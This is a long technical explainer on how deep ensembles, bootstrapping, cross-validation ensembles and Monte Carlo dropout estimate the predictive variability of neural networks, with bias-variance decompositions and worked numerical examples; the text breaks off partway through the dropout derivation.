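# Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, bootstrapping and test-time augmentation as estimates of predictive variability

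## What predictive variability is, and which parts of it can be estimated

Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, bootstrapping and test-time augmentation are four methods for estimating predictive variability, the amount by which a neural network's prediction at a given input would change if the network had been trained differently or the input had been presented differently. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network returns one prediction per input, which is a number in regression and a probability for each class in classification. Training on another sample of examples would have produced a different function, and so would using another seed, the number that fixes the random choices of training, such as the initial weights and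 the order of the examples. A trained network may also give a different output for the same photograph after someone flips or crops it.

Practitioners use predictive variability as a sign of what a model has not learned. If networks that fit the training data about equally well disagree at a new input, the data did not determine the answer there, and it may be wise to ask a human or collect more examples of that kind. All four methods produce several predictions for one input and measure their spread. Each prediction comes from a member, which may be a separately trained network, one network with some of its units switched off, or one network applied to an altered copy of the input. The methods vary different things between members, so their spreads can reflect different parts of the variability.

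### Retraining the network many times

Suppose a weather service trains a network to forecast tomorrow's temperature and could collect unlimited fresh training sets, all of the same size and from the same source. It trains the network on each set with many different seeds, then compares all the networks' forecasts for one fixed input x. Let f(x; D, s) be the forecast of the network trained on dataset D with seed s. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (Neal, Mittal and colleagues, 2018) uses this setup. It adds the randomness of training to an older framework, which Geman and colleagues applied to neural networks in 1992 and in which only the training set varied.

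The variance of all these forecasts splits exactly into two parts, by a rule of probability called the law of total variance:

total variance = average over D of (variance over s) + variance over D of (average over s)

The first term, the seed variance, is the variance of the forecasts when a model is retrained on the same dataset with many seeds, averaged over datasets. The second, the data variance, is the variance across datasets of the forecast averaged over seeds. For example, suppose that training with two seeds gives forecasts of 10 and 14 degrees on the first dataset, and 16 and 20 on the second. The variance within each dataset is 4, so the seed variance is 4. The dataset averages are 12 and 18, so the data variance is 9. The variance of all four forecasts around their mean of 15 is 13, the sum of the two terms.

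In practice, researchers have one dataset. Retraining on it with new seeds takes a lot of compute but is straightforward, and it estimates the seed variance for that dataset, though not the average seed variance over datasets. The data variance is harder to estimate because it depends on datasets that nobody has collected, so any estimate has to imitate them using the available examples. On synthetic problems, and on datasets large enough to split, researchers can run something close to the full experiment and compare estimates against its results.

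Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023) showed in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* that averaging m networks that differ only in their initial weights divides the seed variance by m and leaves the data variance unchanged. In the temperature example, averaging four seeds per dataset would give a variance of 9 + 4/4 = 10, and adding more seeds could not bring it below 9.

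### Noise, missing knowledge and bias

Even a perfect forecaster would be wrong on most days, because the inputs do not fully determine the weather. The remaining randomness in the outcome is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty arises because the model has not learned the true relation between inputs and outcome, and more data or a better model could reduce it. The boundary between the two depends partly on how one poses the problem. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can fall on either side depending on the class of models and the features they receive. For example, a day's weather may be fairly predictable from inputs that include pressure readings but appear random without them.

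Epistemic uncertainty is wider than predictive variability, and bias makes up much of the difference. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction over all training sets and seeds. For squared error the three quantities add up:

expected squared error = noise + (bias)² + variance

Suppose the true average temperature for days like this one is 17 degrees, with a natural variance of 2. The retrained networks' predictions average 15 degrees, with a variance of 13. The squared bias is therefore 4, and the expected squared error is 2 + 4 + 13 = 19.

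The spread of predictions cannot reveal the squared bias of 4, because the variance depends only on the forecasts. If the true average were 25 instead of 17, the squared bias would grow from 4 to 100, but the forecasts and every measure of their disagreement would stay the same. Disagreement therefore cannot distinguish networks that all make the same mistake from networks that are all correct.

*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) divides bias into approximation error and estimation bias. Approximation error arises when no network of the chosen design can represent the truth. It is usually small for large networks, which can represent almost any function. Estimation bias comes from finite data and from regularisation, which includes methods such as early stopping and penalties on large weights that keep a network from fitting every fluctuation in its training examples. Regularisation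 makes the retrained networks more alike, which lowers the variance but raises the bias. Judged by variance alone, the model will therefore appear more certain at the inputs where its bias has increased.

Uncertainty about a network's weights also differs from variability in its outputs, because many settings of a large network's weights represent the same function. For this reason, *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) questions whether the variability of predictions gives a complete picture of epistemic uncertainty. This redundancy seems harmless to someone who cares only about the predictions, but it matters more to Bayesians, who work mainly with the posterior. The posterior is the probability distribution over the weights after seeing the data, and Bayesians use a carefully sampled one as a second standard of comparison.

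### The standard splits

A set of members can supply estimates of both kinds of uncertainty, provided that each member outputs a whole distribution. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, derived the two splits that most later work uses. The one for regression is again the law of total variance. Each member outputs a mean and a variance, and

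total variance = mean of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

The first term represents aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. If four members forecast 10, 14, 16 and 20 degrees, each with a variance of 2, the first term is 2 and the second, the variance of the four forecasts, is 13.

Bias inflates the first term. A network learns its variance from its errors on the training data, and those errors combine noise with mistakes in the learned mean. According to Jiménez and colleagues, under the usual training loss the learned variance tends towards the true noise variance plus the squared error of the learned mean. If the true noise variance is 2 and the network's mean temperature is stuck 2 degrees too low, the network would report a variance near 2 + 4 = 6, and a user would attribute the extra 4 to the weather. They demonstrated the effect on an artificial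 problem whose true function oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left, and is smooth but noisy on the right. A deep ensemble missed the oscillations and reported high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty there, when the reverse was true.

The same thing happens in chemistry, where *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) applies the split to networks that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms. The training labels are deterministic, so there is no noise to learn, and the learned variance captures whatever the model fails to explain. The paper therefore uses "aleatoric" and "epistemic" only as working names for the two terms.

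In classification the usual measure is entropy. For class probabilities p it is minus the sum of p ln p. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and with two classes it reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.693 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), at fifty-fifty. The epistemic score is the mutual information:

mutual information = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

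The subtracted term is the aleatoric part. If the members agree, averaging changes nothing, so the difference is zero. If they are confident but predict different classes, the average is spread out while each member's entropy is low, so the difference is large. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) still applies this split to its ensembles of ten networks.

Depeweg and colleagues also explained why this difference is useful. Under a Bayesian model, it equals the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights from learning the outcome at that input, so a researcher who can label only a few more inputs should choose those where it is highest. They tried this on a toy regression problem with noise that varied across inputs, using the same split for continuous outcomes. Most of the 750 training inputs lay in three clusters, and the epistemic term was highest in the sparsely covered regions between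 them. The total uncertainty did not single out those regions, because the noise masked them.

### Bregman Information

Mutual information is computed from the members' predictions, without reference to prediction error. Gruber and Buettner (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition*, started from prediction error and asked what replaces the variance when the loss is not squared error. The derivation for class probabilities takes only a few steps.

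A classification network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. To get probabilities, one raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum. The logarithm of that sum has the name LogSumExp. The standard loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the class that occurred, which works out as

loss = LogSumExp(z) − (score of the class that occurred)

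where z is the list of scores. Average this loss over all retrained networks. Then compare it with the loss of one central prediction, made by averaging the scores first. The score of the class that occurred enters both in the same way, as a plain average, and cancels. The difference is

Bregman Information = mean of LogSumExp(z) − LogSumExp(mean of z)

That is the variance term, which is never negative because LogSumExp is convex, and is zero when all members give the same probabilities. The remainder is the expected loss of the central prediction. It is the sum of the noise, which is the entropy of the true class probabilities, and the bias, which is a distance between the true and central probabilities. The expected loss is therefore again noise plus bias plus variance.

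Bregman Information is the mean of a convex function minus the function of the mean. If the function is squaring, this is the ordinary variance. Gruber and Buettner proved that a term of this form appears for every strictly proper score, meaning any loss that is lowest on average only when the prediction equals the true distribution. They also proved a law of total variance for it, so it has a data part and a seed part, as the variance of the temperature forecasts did. Applying the formula directly to a few members gives an estimate that is too low on average. For ordinary variance, the estimate from four independent members is on average three quarters of the true value.

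### Two inputs with the same average

Suppose an ensemble has four members and the problem has two classes. At input A, all four members give the first class a probability of 0.5. At input B, they give it 0.05, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.95. The average is 0.5 at both inputs, so a user who saw only the average could not tell them apart.

The entropy of the average is 0.693 at both inputs. At A each member's entropy is also 0.693, so the mutual information is 0. At B each member's entropy is 0.199, so the mutual information is about 0.49 nats. With two classes, Bregman Information depends only on the difference u between the two scores, and LogSumExp reduces to ln(1 + e^u). At A every u is 0, so the Bregman Information is 0. At B the values of u are −2.94 and 2.94, where the function equals 0.05 and 3.00, with a mean of 1.52. The mean of u is 0, where the function equals 0.69, so the Bregman Information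 is the difference, about 0.83.

B appears to reflect ignorance, but A reflects pure chance only if the members' predictions are right. Suppose the first class actually occurs 95 per cent of the time at A. Then the noise is 0.199, the bias is 0.495, and both measures of disagreement are still 0. The regret, the model's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor, is also 0.495 and consists entirely of bias.

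The two scores at B differ because they measure distance from the centre in opposite directions. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, show that mutual information is a Bregman variance taken around the average of the probabilities instead of the average of the logits. It belongs to a different loss, which scores outcomes drawn from the model against the true probabilities. The two centres can differ considerably. Two members at 0.5 and 0.99 have an average probability of 0.745, while averaging their logits gives 0.909. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, explains that the ordinary loss requires the average of the logits because the bias and the variance do not separate cleanly around any other centre. The gap between the scores also widens when members are very confident. Moving the members at B out to 0.001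 and 0.999 raises the mutual information only to 0.685, close to its ceiling of ln 2, but raises the Bregman Information to 2.76.

A more serious dispute concerns how mutual information depends on the members' probabilities as well as the gap between them. Two members at 0.35 and 0.65 have a mutual information of 0.046. At 0.01 and 0.31, the gap is the same but the mutual information more than doubles, to 0.102. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) counts this among several violations of desirable properties that Wimmer and colleagues identified in 2023, and prefers the plain variance of each class probability, which is 0.0225 in both cases. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, consider the same behaviour reasonable. They proved that with much data and a correct model, mutual information for two classes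 approaches the variance of the prediction divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. The same variance therefore gives a higher mutual information where the outcome is nearly certain, which is where further data could remove most of the doubt. Variance seems better for measuring disagreement alone, and mutual information for measuring the expected gain from more data.

Whether disagreement between members counts as "epistemic" also depends on how the ensemble will be used. Alamri and colleagues compare two users of the same ensemble. The first will pick a single member and deploy it, so the disagreement is real uncertainty about which model will be in use. The second deploys the average of all the members, which is a single predictor. Its output at B is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693, and the 0.49 of disagreement becomes part of what looks like noise.

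### What the members have in common

Neither score at B shows why the members disagree. Suppose the four members come from two datasets with two seeds each. If each dataset produced one member at 0.05 and one at 0.95, all the disagreement comes from the seeds. If the first dataset produced both low members and the second both high ones, it all comes from the data. Jain and Bates give a formula that separates the two cases by splitting mutual information into a part from resampling the data and a part from the seeds, as the law of total variance does with variance in regression. In the first case the data part is 0 and the seed part is 0.49, and in the second these values are swapped.

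The four numbers alone are not enough to compute that split. One also has to know how the members were produced, and in particular what they share, because anything identical across members cannot contribute to their spread. Gruber proposes all four methods as practical approximations of Bregman Information, but they hold different things fixed. Test-time augmentation even varies the presentation of the input, which the retraining experiment kept constant.

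| Method | What it randomises | What all members share |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | The training sample, by redrawing or reweighting the examples; usually the seed as well | The original pool of examples, the network design, the input |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which hidden units are switched off at prediction time | One training run, the input |
| Deep ensembles | The seed: initial weights and the order of the data | The training set, the network design, the input |
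| Test-time augmentation | The input, through changes such as flips, crops or rotations | One trained network |

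## Bootstrapping: training on resampled data

Bootstrapping resamples one dataset to approximate other training sets that could have been collected. *Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979) introduced the technique to estimate how much a statistic, such as a median or a regression coefficient, would vary from one sample to another. It is the only one of the four methods that directly targets the data variance.

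### Using the sample in place of the population

The true distribution of the data is unknown, so Efron replaced it with the distribution of the observed sample, which gives each of the n examples a probability of 1/n. The bootstrap draws new samples of size n from this distribution, recomputes the statistic on each one, and uses the spread of the results to estimate the statistic's variability. This estimate would be exact if the observed distribution were the true one, so it should be close when the sample represents the population well.

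If it rained on 30 of 100 days, the proportion of rainy days in the resamples has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7/100 = 0.0021, matching the textbook formula. The bootstrap is more useful where no such formula exists, though its estimates are noisy when the sample is small. Efron used it to estimate a scaled measure of the error in the median of 13 observations. The true value was 0.95, and over 200 trials the estimates averaged 1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.31.

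To bootstrap a network, the researcher draws n training examples with replacement, trains a network from scratch on the resample, and repeats this as often as compute allows. If each resample gets a new seed, the spread of the networks' predictions at a new input estimates the total variance, which was 13 in the temperature example. To estimate the data variance alone, the researcher has to train networks with several seeds on each resample, or estimate the seed variance separately and subtract it.

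On average, a resample contains about 63.2 per cent of the distinct training examples, and repeats fill the remaining places. Each draw misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/n, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, or 0.368, as n grows. About 37 per cent of the examples occur once, 18 per cent twice and 8 per cent three times or more. With a training set of 50,000 images, each member trains on about 31,600 distinct images.

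### Simulated targets and random weights

Other versions of the bootstrap keep every example. For regression, Efron proposed fitting the model once and collecting its errors on the training data, called residuals. Adding a randomly chosen residual to each fitted value gives new targets for the same inputs, and refitting the model to them gives a new ensemble member. This residual bootstrap assumes that the fitted function has roughly the right shape and that the noise has the same distribution at every input. The parametric bootstrap draws the new targets from a noise distribution that the model estimates, so the amount of noise can vary between inputs. Resampling whole examples, often called the pairs bootstrap because each example is an input-target pair, requires neither of the residual bootstrap's assumptions.

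In *The Bayesian Bootstrap* (1981), Rubin used random weights instead of resampling. Every example stays in the training set, and a random weight multiplies its contribution to the loss. The weights follow a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1. To generate them, one draws an exponential random number for each example and divides it by the sum of all the draws. Ordinary resampling also weights examples, by the number of times each is drawn, and more than a third of these weights are zero. When both kinds of weight are scaled to average 1, their variances are close to 1, so the two methods give similar spreads in large samples. Lo (1987), in *A Large Sample Study of the Bayesian Bootstrap*, gave a large-sample justification for Rubin's version. Hjort (1991), in *Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping*, found that Rubin's version agrees to first order with Efron's and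 with an exact Bayesian analysis when the quantity of interest depends smoothly on the data.

Rubin's method simulates a posterior, whereas Efron's simulates repeated sampling. Rubin warned that both rest on rather peculiar assumptions which users should check. One is that anything absent from the sample has zero probability. If the weather service has no records from a heatwave, no resampling or reweighting will produce a training set that includes one. The networks may still disagree about heatwaves, but only because they extrapolate differently from ordinary days.

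### Bagging and the first uses with networks

In 1996 Breiman proposed bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, which averages the predictions of models trained on bootstrap samples. Bagging uses these models to improve accuracy rather than to estimate variability, so it can ignore the spread of their predictions. It works well for decision trees, which can change a great deal when a few training examples change.

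Meanwhile, statisticians and neural-network researchers were trying the bootstrap to measure uncertainty. In 1996 Tibshirani compared several ways of estimating the standard error of a network's predictions and found that bootstrap methods performed best, partly because they captured the effect of the starting weights. Retraining from new starting weights gives that advantage even without resampling. In 1997 Heskes used bootstrapped networks to build confidence intervals, which should contain the true average outcome at an input, and wider prediction intervals, which should contain the next observation. He estimated the noise from examples left out of the resamples, because errors on the training examples tend to understate the noise.

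### When the variance is right

Efron explained why the bootstrap works when the data can take only a finite number of values. As the sample grows, the observed frequencies approach the true probabilities. If the statistic depends smoothly on those frequencies, it is almost linear in them near the true probabilities. The real sampling error and the bootstrap's approximation of it then approach the same normal distribution. This argument needs a sample that is large compared with the number of things to estimate, and a statistic that responds smoothly to small changes in the data. A large network may not meet either condition, because it may have far more weights than training examples, and a slightly different dataset can lead training to a quite different solution.

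Bootstrapping is unreliable even for linear regression when the number of coefficients, p, is a sizeable fraction of the number of examples, n. In *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, El Karoui and Purdom (2016) simulated datasets of 500 examples for which the linear model was exactly true. They built 95 per cent intervals for a single coefficient, which should miss the true value 5 per cent of the time.

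The residual bootstrap gave intervals that were too narrow. They missed 10 to 15 per cent of the time when p/n was 0.3 and about 20 per cent when it was 0.5. A least-squares fit absorbs some of the noise, so the residuals have only a fraction 1 − p/n of the true noise variance. At p/n = 0.5, the simulated targets therefore have half the noise variance they should. Rescaling the residuals fixed the intervals for least squares, but the corresponding correction did not help with losses that are less sensitive to outliers.

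The pairs bootstrap erred in the other direction, overestimating the variance at p/n = 0.3 by a factor of about 1.3 for least squares and about 2 for the other losses. At p/n = 0.5, El Karoui and Purdom's theory gives a factor of 3 for least squares, and in the simulations the intervals almost always contained the true value because they were 80 per cent wider than necessary. Losing distinct examples matters a great deal here because the original data contain two examples per coefficient at p/n = 0.5, but a resample contains only about 1.26 distinct ones. Above p/n = 0.632, a typical resample no longer determines the coefficients.

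El Karoui and Purdom corrected the pairs bootstrap by moving the random weights slightly closer to 1, which brought the miss rates to between 5 and 6 per cent. However, the result was sensitive to the size of the adjustment. At p/n = 0.5, setting their adjustment parameter to 0.95 instead of 0.92 made the variance about 30 per cent too large. The correct value also depends on how the inputs are distributed, so a practitioner would need to know much more about the data than the bootstrap was meant to require.

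Their analysis stops at p = n, and many networks have p well above n. The residual bootstrap would fairly clearly underestimate variance for a network that fits its training targets almost perfectly, because the residuals, and so the estimated variance, would be close to zero. For the pairs bootstrap, the linear results suggest an overestimate, but researchers who compared it with networks trained on fresh data found an underestimate. Trained networks apparently regularise and extrapolate too differently from least squares for the direction of the error to carry over.

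### Why deep learning mostly dropped the bootstrap

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). They considered bootstrapping the members but decided against it because deep networks usually perform better with more data, and each bootstrapped member would train on only 63 per cent of the distinct examples. Random initial weights and shuffled data already made the members different enough to work well in practice.

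Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, tested whether the bootstrap performs poorly only because it discards examples. Even after they adjusted for the percentage of unique examples in the resampled training sets, bootstrapped ensembles gave no benefit over simpler baselines. This led them to question whether randomising the data is a useful source of uncertainty in deep learning. According to *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021), their work indicates that an ensemble trained on random subsets does not seem to outperform a single network trained on all the data. In later bagging experiments in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024), the missing examples hurt the individual networks, and the bootstrapped ensembles performed worse in every experiment.

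The evidence that bootstrapping does not improve image classifiers is therefore fairly consistent. But it mostly concerns the quality of the averaged prediction, and an ensemble can predict slightly worse while its spread better matches the variability one wants to measure. A small data variance would also explain part of the result. Jain and Bates used bootstrapping to split mutual information into contributions from seeds and data, and found that seeds contributed more across their deep learning tasks.

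### Target noise, random priors and joint prediction

*Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) raises another objection to relying on seeds alone. In linear regression with a loss that has a single minimum, training reaches the same solution from every starting point, so an ensemble whose members differ only in their initial weights has no spread, even with just three noisy training examples. Ensembles of deep networks do have spread because their loss has many minima, but that spread depends on the shape of the loss and isn't guaranteed to match what the data leave uncertain.

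Dwaracherla and colleagues proved that an infinitely large ensemble gives the exact posterior in linear regression if two things are added to its training. First, each member trains on targets with fresh random noise added, in the same amount as the real data contain. They count this as a form of bootstrapping. Second, a penalty pulls each member's coefficients towards its own random draw from the prior, the distribution that expresses what one believes before seeing the data.

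Suppose, for example, that a weather station's thermometer has an unknown constant error. The prior for that error has mean 0 and variance 1, and four readings each measure it with a noise variance of 4. Precision, the inverse of variance, adds up across sources of information, so the posterior precision is 1/1 + 4/4 = 2 and the posterior variance is 0.5. With the correct weights, each member's solution is half the sum of its random guess and the average of its noisy targets. Across members, the guess has variance 1 and the average of the added noise has variance 4/4 = 1, so the solutions have variance (1 + 1)/2² = 0.5, which equals the posterior variance.

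If the members have random guesses but no target noise, the variance is only 0.25. Doubling the variance of the guesses corrects this, but it fails at another station with a better thermometer, whose noise variance is 0.25. The correct posterior variance there is 1/17, or 0.059, but random guesses with a variance of 2 give 0.007, less than an eighth of it. No single scale for the guesses gives the correct variance at both stations. Dwaracherla and colleagues proved more generally that, without target noise, the minimum distance between the posterior and an ensemble with the correct mean is zero only if the ratio of signal to noise is the same in every direction of the input space.

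For networks, a random prior function replaced the random guess. This function is a second network with random weights that are never trained. Its output is added to the trainable network's output, and training adjusts only the trainable network until the sum fits the data. Far from the data, training doesn't correct for the random network's output, so the ensemble members tend to disagree there. The bootstrapping consisted of giving the training examples random weights, fixed at the start of training.

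They also scored ensembles on joint predictions, which cover several inputs at once, whereas the usual tests score one input at a time. Suppose an ensemble labels ten photographs of the same unfamiliar animal. In one ensemble, half the members give "fox" a probability of 1 on every photograph and the other half give "dog" a probability of 1. In another, every member gives each label a probability of 0.5 on each photograph. Both ensembles give "fox" a probability of 0.5 for any single photograph. The probability that all ten show a fox is 0.5 under the divided ensemble and 0.5¹⁰, about 0.001, under the other. Only the divided ensemble reflects that its errors on the ten photographs would occur together.

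Dwaracherla and colleagues compared three ensembles: one with only random starts, one that added prior functions, and one that added both prior functions and bootstrapping. On synthetic classification problems with 100-dimensional inputs, none of them differed detectably from a single network when scored one input at a time. On joint predictions, random starts helped somewhat and prior functions helped much more. Bootstrapping added nothing further when the researchers tuned the settings for each problem, but it did help when they used one setting for all the problems. They then made the noise uneven by changing a quarter of the training labels in one of the two classes. With this uneven noise, bootstrapping improved joint predictions even with the best settings, but it did not detectably improve predictions for single inputs.

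The results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, followed the same pattern. The team used training sets of 10, 100, 1,000 and 50,000 images and ensembles of ten networks. Each network kept each training example with a probability of 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. With clean labels, bootstrapping gave no advantage over well-tuned prior functions, and keeping only half the examples made the predictions worse. For a second test, the team relabelled a quarter of the images in five classes as members of the other five. Keeping 75 or 90 per cent of the examples then gave a clear advantage on joint predictions, and keeping 90 per cent also helped on single inputs.

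These results limit the conclusion of Nixon and colleagues without contradicting it. Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that the earlier work used small ensembles and problems with little noise, and scored predictions one input at a time. But their own best versions on CIFAR-10 poorly approximate drawing new datasets. When each example stays with probability 0.9, the weights have a variance of about 0.11, compared with about 1 in Efron's bootstrap. In a large sample with a smooth statistic, the variance due to the data would be about a ninth of the correct size, so better joint predictions do not show that an ensemble has measured this variance correctly.

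They may still lead to better decisions. In a small simulated problem with four possible actions, some with noisier rewards than others, a program repeatedly picked a random ensemble member and took the action that member predicted would be best. Compared with always taking the best action, the ensemble with only random starts lost far more reward than the others, and the one with both prior functions and bootstrapping lost the least.

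### Repeating only the end of training

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, estimate the data variance without giving up training examples. They start with an ordinary deep ensemble for regression, in which each network outputs a mean and a noise variance, and save a copy of each network 70 per cent of the way through training. After training, they use each network's means and variances to simulate new targets for the original inputs, as in the parametric bootstrap. They then return to the saved copy and repeat the last 30 per cent of training on these targets.

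Starting from a late copy is meant to keep the network near the same minimum of the loss, so that the change in its prediction reflects the new targets and little of the randomness of training. The average squared change over the members estimates the data variance, and the spread of the original members estimates the seed variance. The ensemble's final prediction is still the average of the original networks, so its accuracy does not suffer. The confidence interval is

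average prediction ± t × √(data variance + seed variance / M)

where M is the number of members and t comes from Student's t distribution. For an 80 per cent interval with five members, t is about 1.53. With the temperature example's data variance of 9 and seed variance of 4, the interval extends 4.8 degrees either way. An interval built only from the spread of the five original members would extend about 3.1 degrees.

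Testing whether such intervals contain the true value as often as they should requires knowing that value. Sluijterman and colleagues therefore fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to each of eight standard regression datasets and treated the forest as the true function. They took the noise variance from a second forest. They then simulated 100 sets of targets per dataset, trained new ensembles on each set, and counted how often the 80 per cent confidence interval at each test input contained the true value. The table gives the average squared gap between that frequency and 0.8, so lower is better. The dropout column shows results for a version of Monte Carlo dropout that learns its dropout rate.

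| Simulation based on | Bootstrapped deep ensemble | Deep ensemble | Ordinary bootstrap | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.078 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.078 |
| Concrete | 0.026 | 0.082 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Energy | 0.040 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 0.015 |
| Kin8nm | 0.0078 | 0.0063 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Naval | 0.021 | 0.036 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Power | 0.085 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Yacht | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
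| Wine | 0.0089 | 0.026 | 0.086 | 0.26 |

Adding the data variance improved on the plain deep ensemble in seven of the eight cases. The ordinary bootstrap did worse than both in all eight. An interval that never contained the truth would score 0.64, and the ordinary bootstrap scored close to that on Kin8nm, so its intervals there almost always missed. This is surprising because they were nearly as wide on average as the deep ensemble's (0.12 against 0.14), and the ordinary bootstrap's prediction error was often only about 20 per cent higher. Some of the failure may be due to this implementation.

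The method also split the variance fairly well. On four of the simulations, the researchers trained 50 networks with different simulated targets to find the true total variance. For Concrete it was 13.03, and the method's estimates of 6.02 for the data and 6.45 for the seeds sum to 12.47. The sums for Boston and Energy were also within 5 per cent of the true totals, but the sum for Kin8nm was 22 per cent too high. In a separate experiment on protein data, the data variance was larger than the seed variance with fewer than 5,000 training examples and remained considerable with more. This differs from Jain and Bates's finding that seeds dominate, probably in part because the datasets and networks here are small.

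In this method, "data variance" covers only variation in the targets, because the inputs stay fixed. The estimate therefore omits the variability due to which inputs were collected. The formula also assumes that the networks have no bias. At some inputs in the Boston simulation, the bias was large and the intervals often missed the truth, as did those of the plain deep ensemble. Sluijterman and colleagues advise against using confidence intervals to detect out-of-distribution inputs, because the intervals' assumptions fail where there is little training data.

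### Reusing cross-validation models

Cross-validation also produces networks with different training sets, which some researchers use as an ensemble. nnU-Net, a widely used program for outlining organs and tumours in medical images, by default divides the training data into fifths and trains five networks, each leaving out a different fifth. This five-fold cross-validation estimates accuracy on data not used for training. The five networks can then form an ensemble without further training, and many researchers treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

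Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Folds*, examined 14 studies of uncertainty in image segmentation. Ten described their method as a deep ensemble, but seven of those had used cross-validation models. Unlike the members of a deep ensemble, cross-validation models are trained on different data as well as with different seeds, so their spread mixes the two sources of variance.

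The mixture does not estimate the total variance either. Any two of the five networks share three quarters of their training examples, so they differ much less than networks trained on independent datasets would. If each prediction were a simple average of the training targets, the variance across the five would be about a quarter of the true data variance. Statisticians using the jackknife, an older relative of the bootstrap that leaves out part of the data at a time, multiply the spread to correct for this. Practitioners who reuse cross-validation networks generally do not, and doing so would also inflate the seed variance.

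Kirscher and colleagues compared deep ensembles with cross-validation ensembles by training both with the same network design and settings on pelvic MRI scans, abdominal CT scans and photographs of the retina. Several experts had outlined each image. The two ensembles were almost equally accurate, but the deep ensemble was better calibrated on all three datasets, with average calibration errors of 0.167, 0.183 and 0.179, compared with 0.193, 0.196 and 0.199 for the cross-validation ensemble. The deep ensemble also ranked likely failures slightly better, although none of those differences was statistically significant. The cross-validation ensemble's uncertainty matched the experts' disagreement slightly better on the CT scans and retinal photographs. On images from other hospitals or with unusual pathologies, neither was consistently better.

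Each cross-validation network was trained on only 80 per cent of the data, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of varying the data from that of having less of it. Kirscher and colleagues recommend the deep ensemble for flagging cases that a doctor should check, and provide a small modification to nnU-Net that trains all five networks on the full dataset with different random seeds.

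## Monte Carlo dropout: randomly switching off units at prediction time

Monte Carlo dropout obtains many predictions from a single trained network by switching off a different random selection of its units each time. A unit computes one of the network's intermediate values from the layer before it, and switching it off sets that value to zero. The method doesn't require resampled data, and it avoids retraining, which is the most computationally demanding part of the bootstrap.

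Srivastava and colleagues proposed dropout in 2014 as a way to prevent overfitting, which means fitting accidental features of the training examples, with little extra computation. During training, each unit in the chosen layers has a fixed probability, the dropout rate, of having its output set to zero. Every example gets a new random pattern of zeros, or mask, so no unit can depend on particular other units being present. Most software also divides the remaining outputs by the probability of being kept, which leaves each unit's average output unchanged. Engineers usually switch dropout off after training, so the network gives one prediction per input.

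Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on at prediction time. The user runs the same input through the network T times, with a new random dropout mask each time, then takes the average output as the prediction and the spread as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. In classification, the user averages the class probabilities and can also compute the mutual information between the predicted class and the network's weights.

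All the members come from one training run on one dataset, so the method does not directly sample either the data variance or the seed variance, and the members tend to be more alike than separately trained networks. The justification for treating their spread as epistemic uncertainty is instead Bayesian.

### From dropout to an approximate posterior

For a large network, nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Variational inference replaces it with the closest distribution from some simpler family. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under the simpler distribution q of the logarithm of q divided by the posterior. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising

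−(average under q of the log-probability of the training data) + KL divergence of q from the prior

The first term favours weights that fit the data, and the second keeps q close to the prior.

Dropout defines the family of distributions that q belongs to. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting a column of the next layer's weight matrix to zero. Each mask therefore corresponds to one setting of the weights, and drawing masks at random defines a distribution over weights. With the dropout rate fixed, only the underlying weight matrices in q can be adjusted, and ordinary training already adjusts these.

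Two approximations then turn the variational objective into the usual training loss. For each example, Gal and Ghahramani replaced the average over all masks with a single random mask, as dropout training does. If the noise is normal with precision τ (the inverse of its variance), the log-probability term becomes τ/2 times the squared error, plus a constant. They then approximated the divergence from the prior by a penalty on the squared weights. Dividing everything by τ and by the number of examples N gives

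½ × (average squared error) + [(1 − r) l² / (2τN)] × (sum of squared weights)

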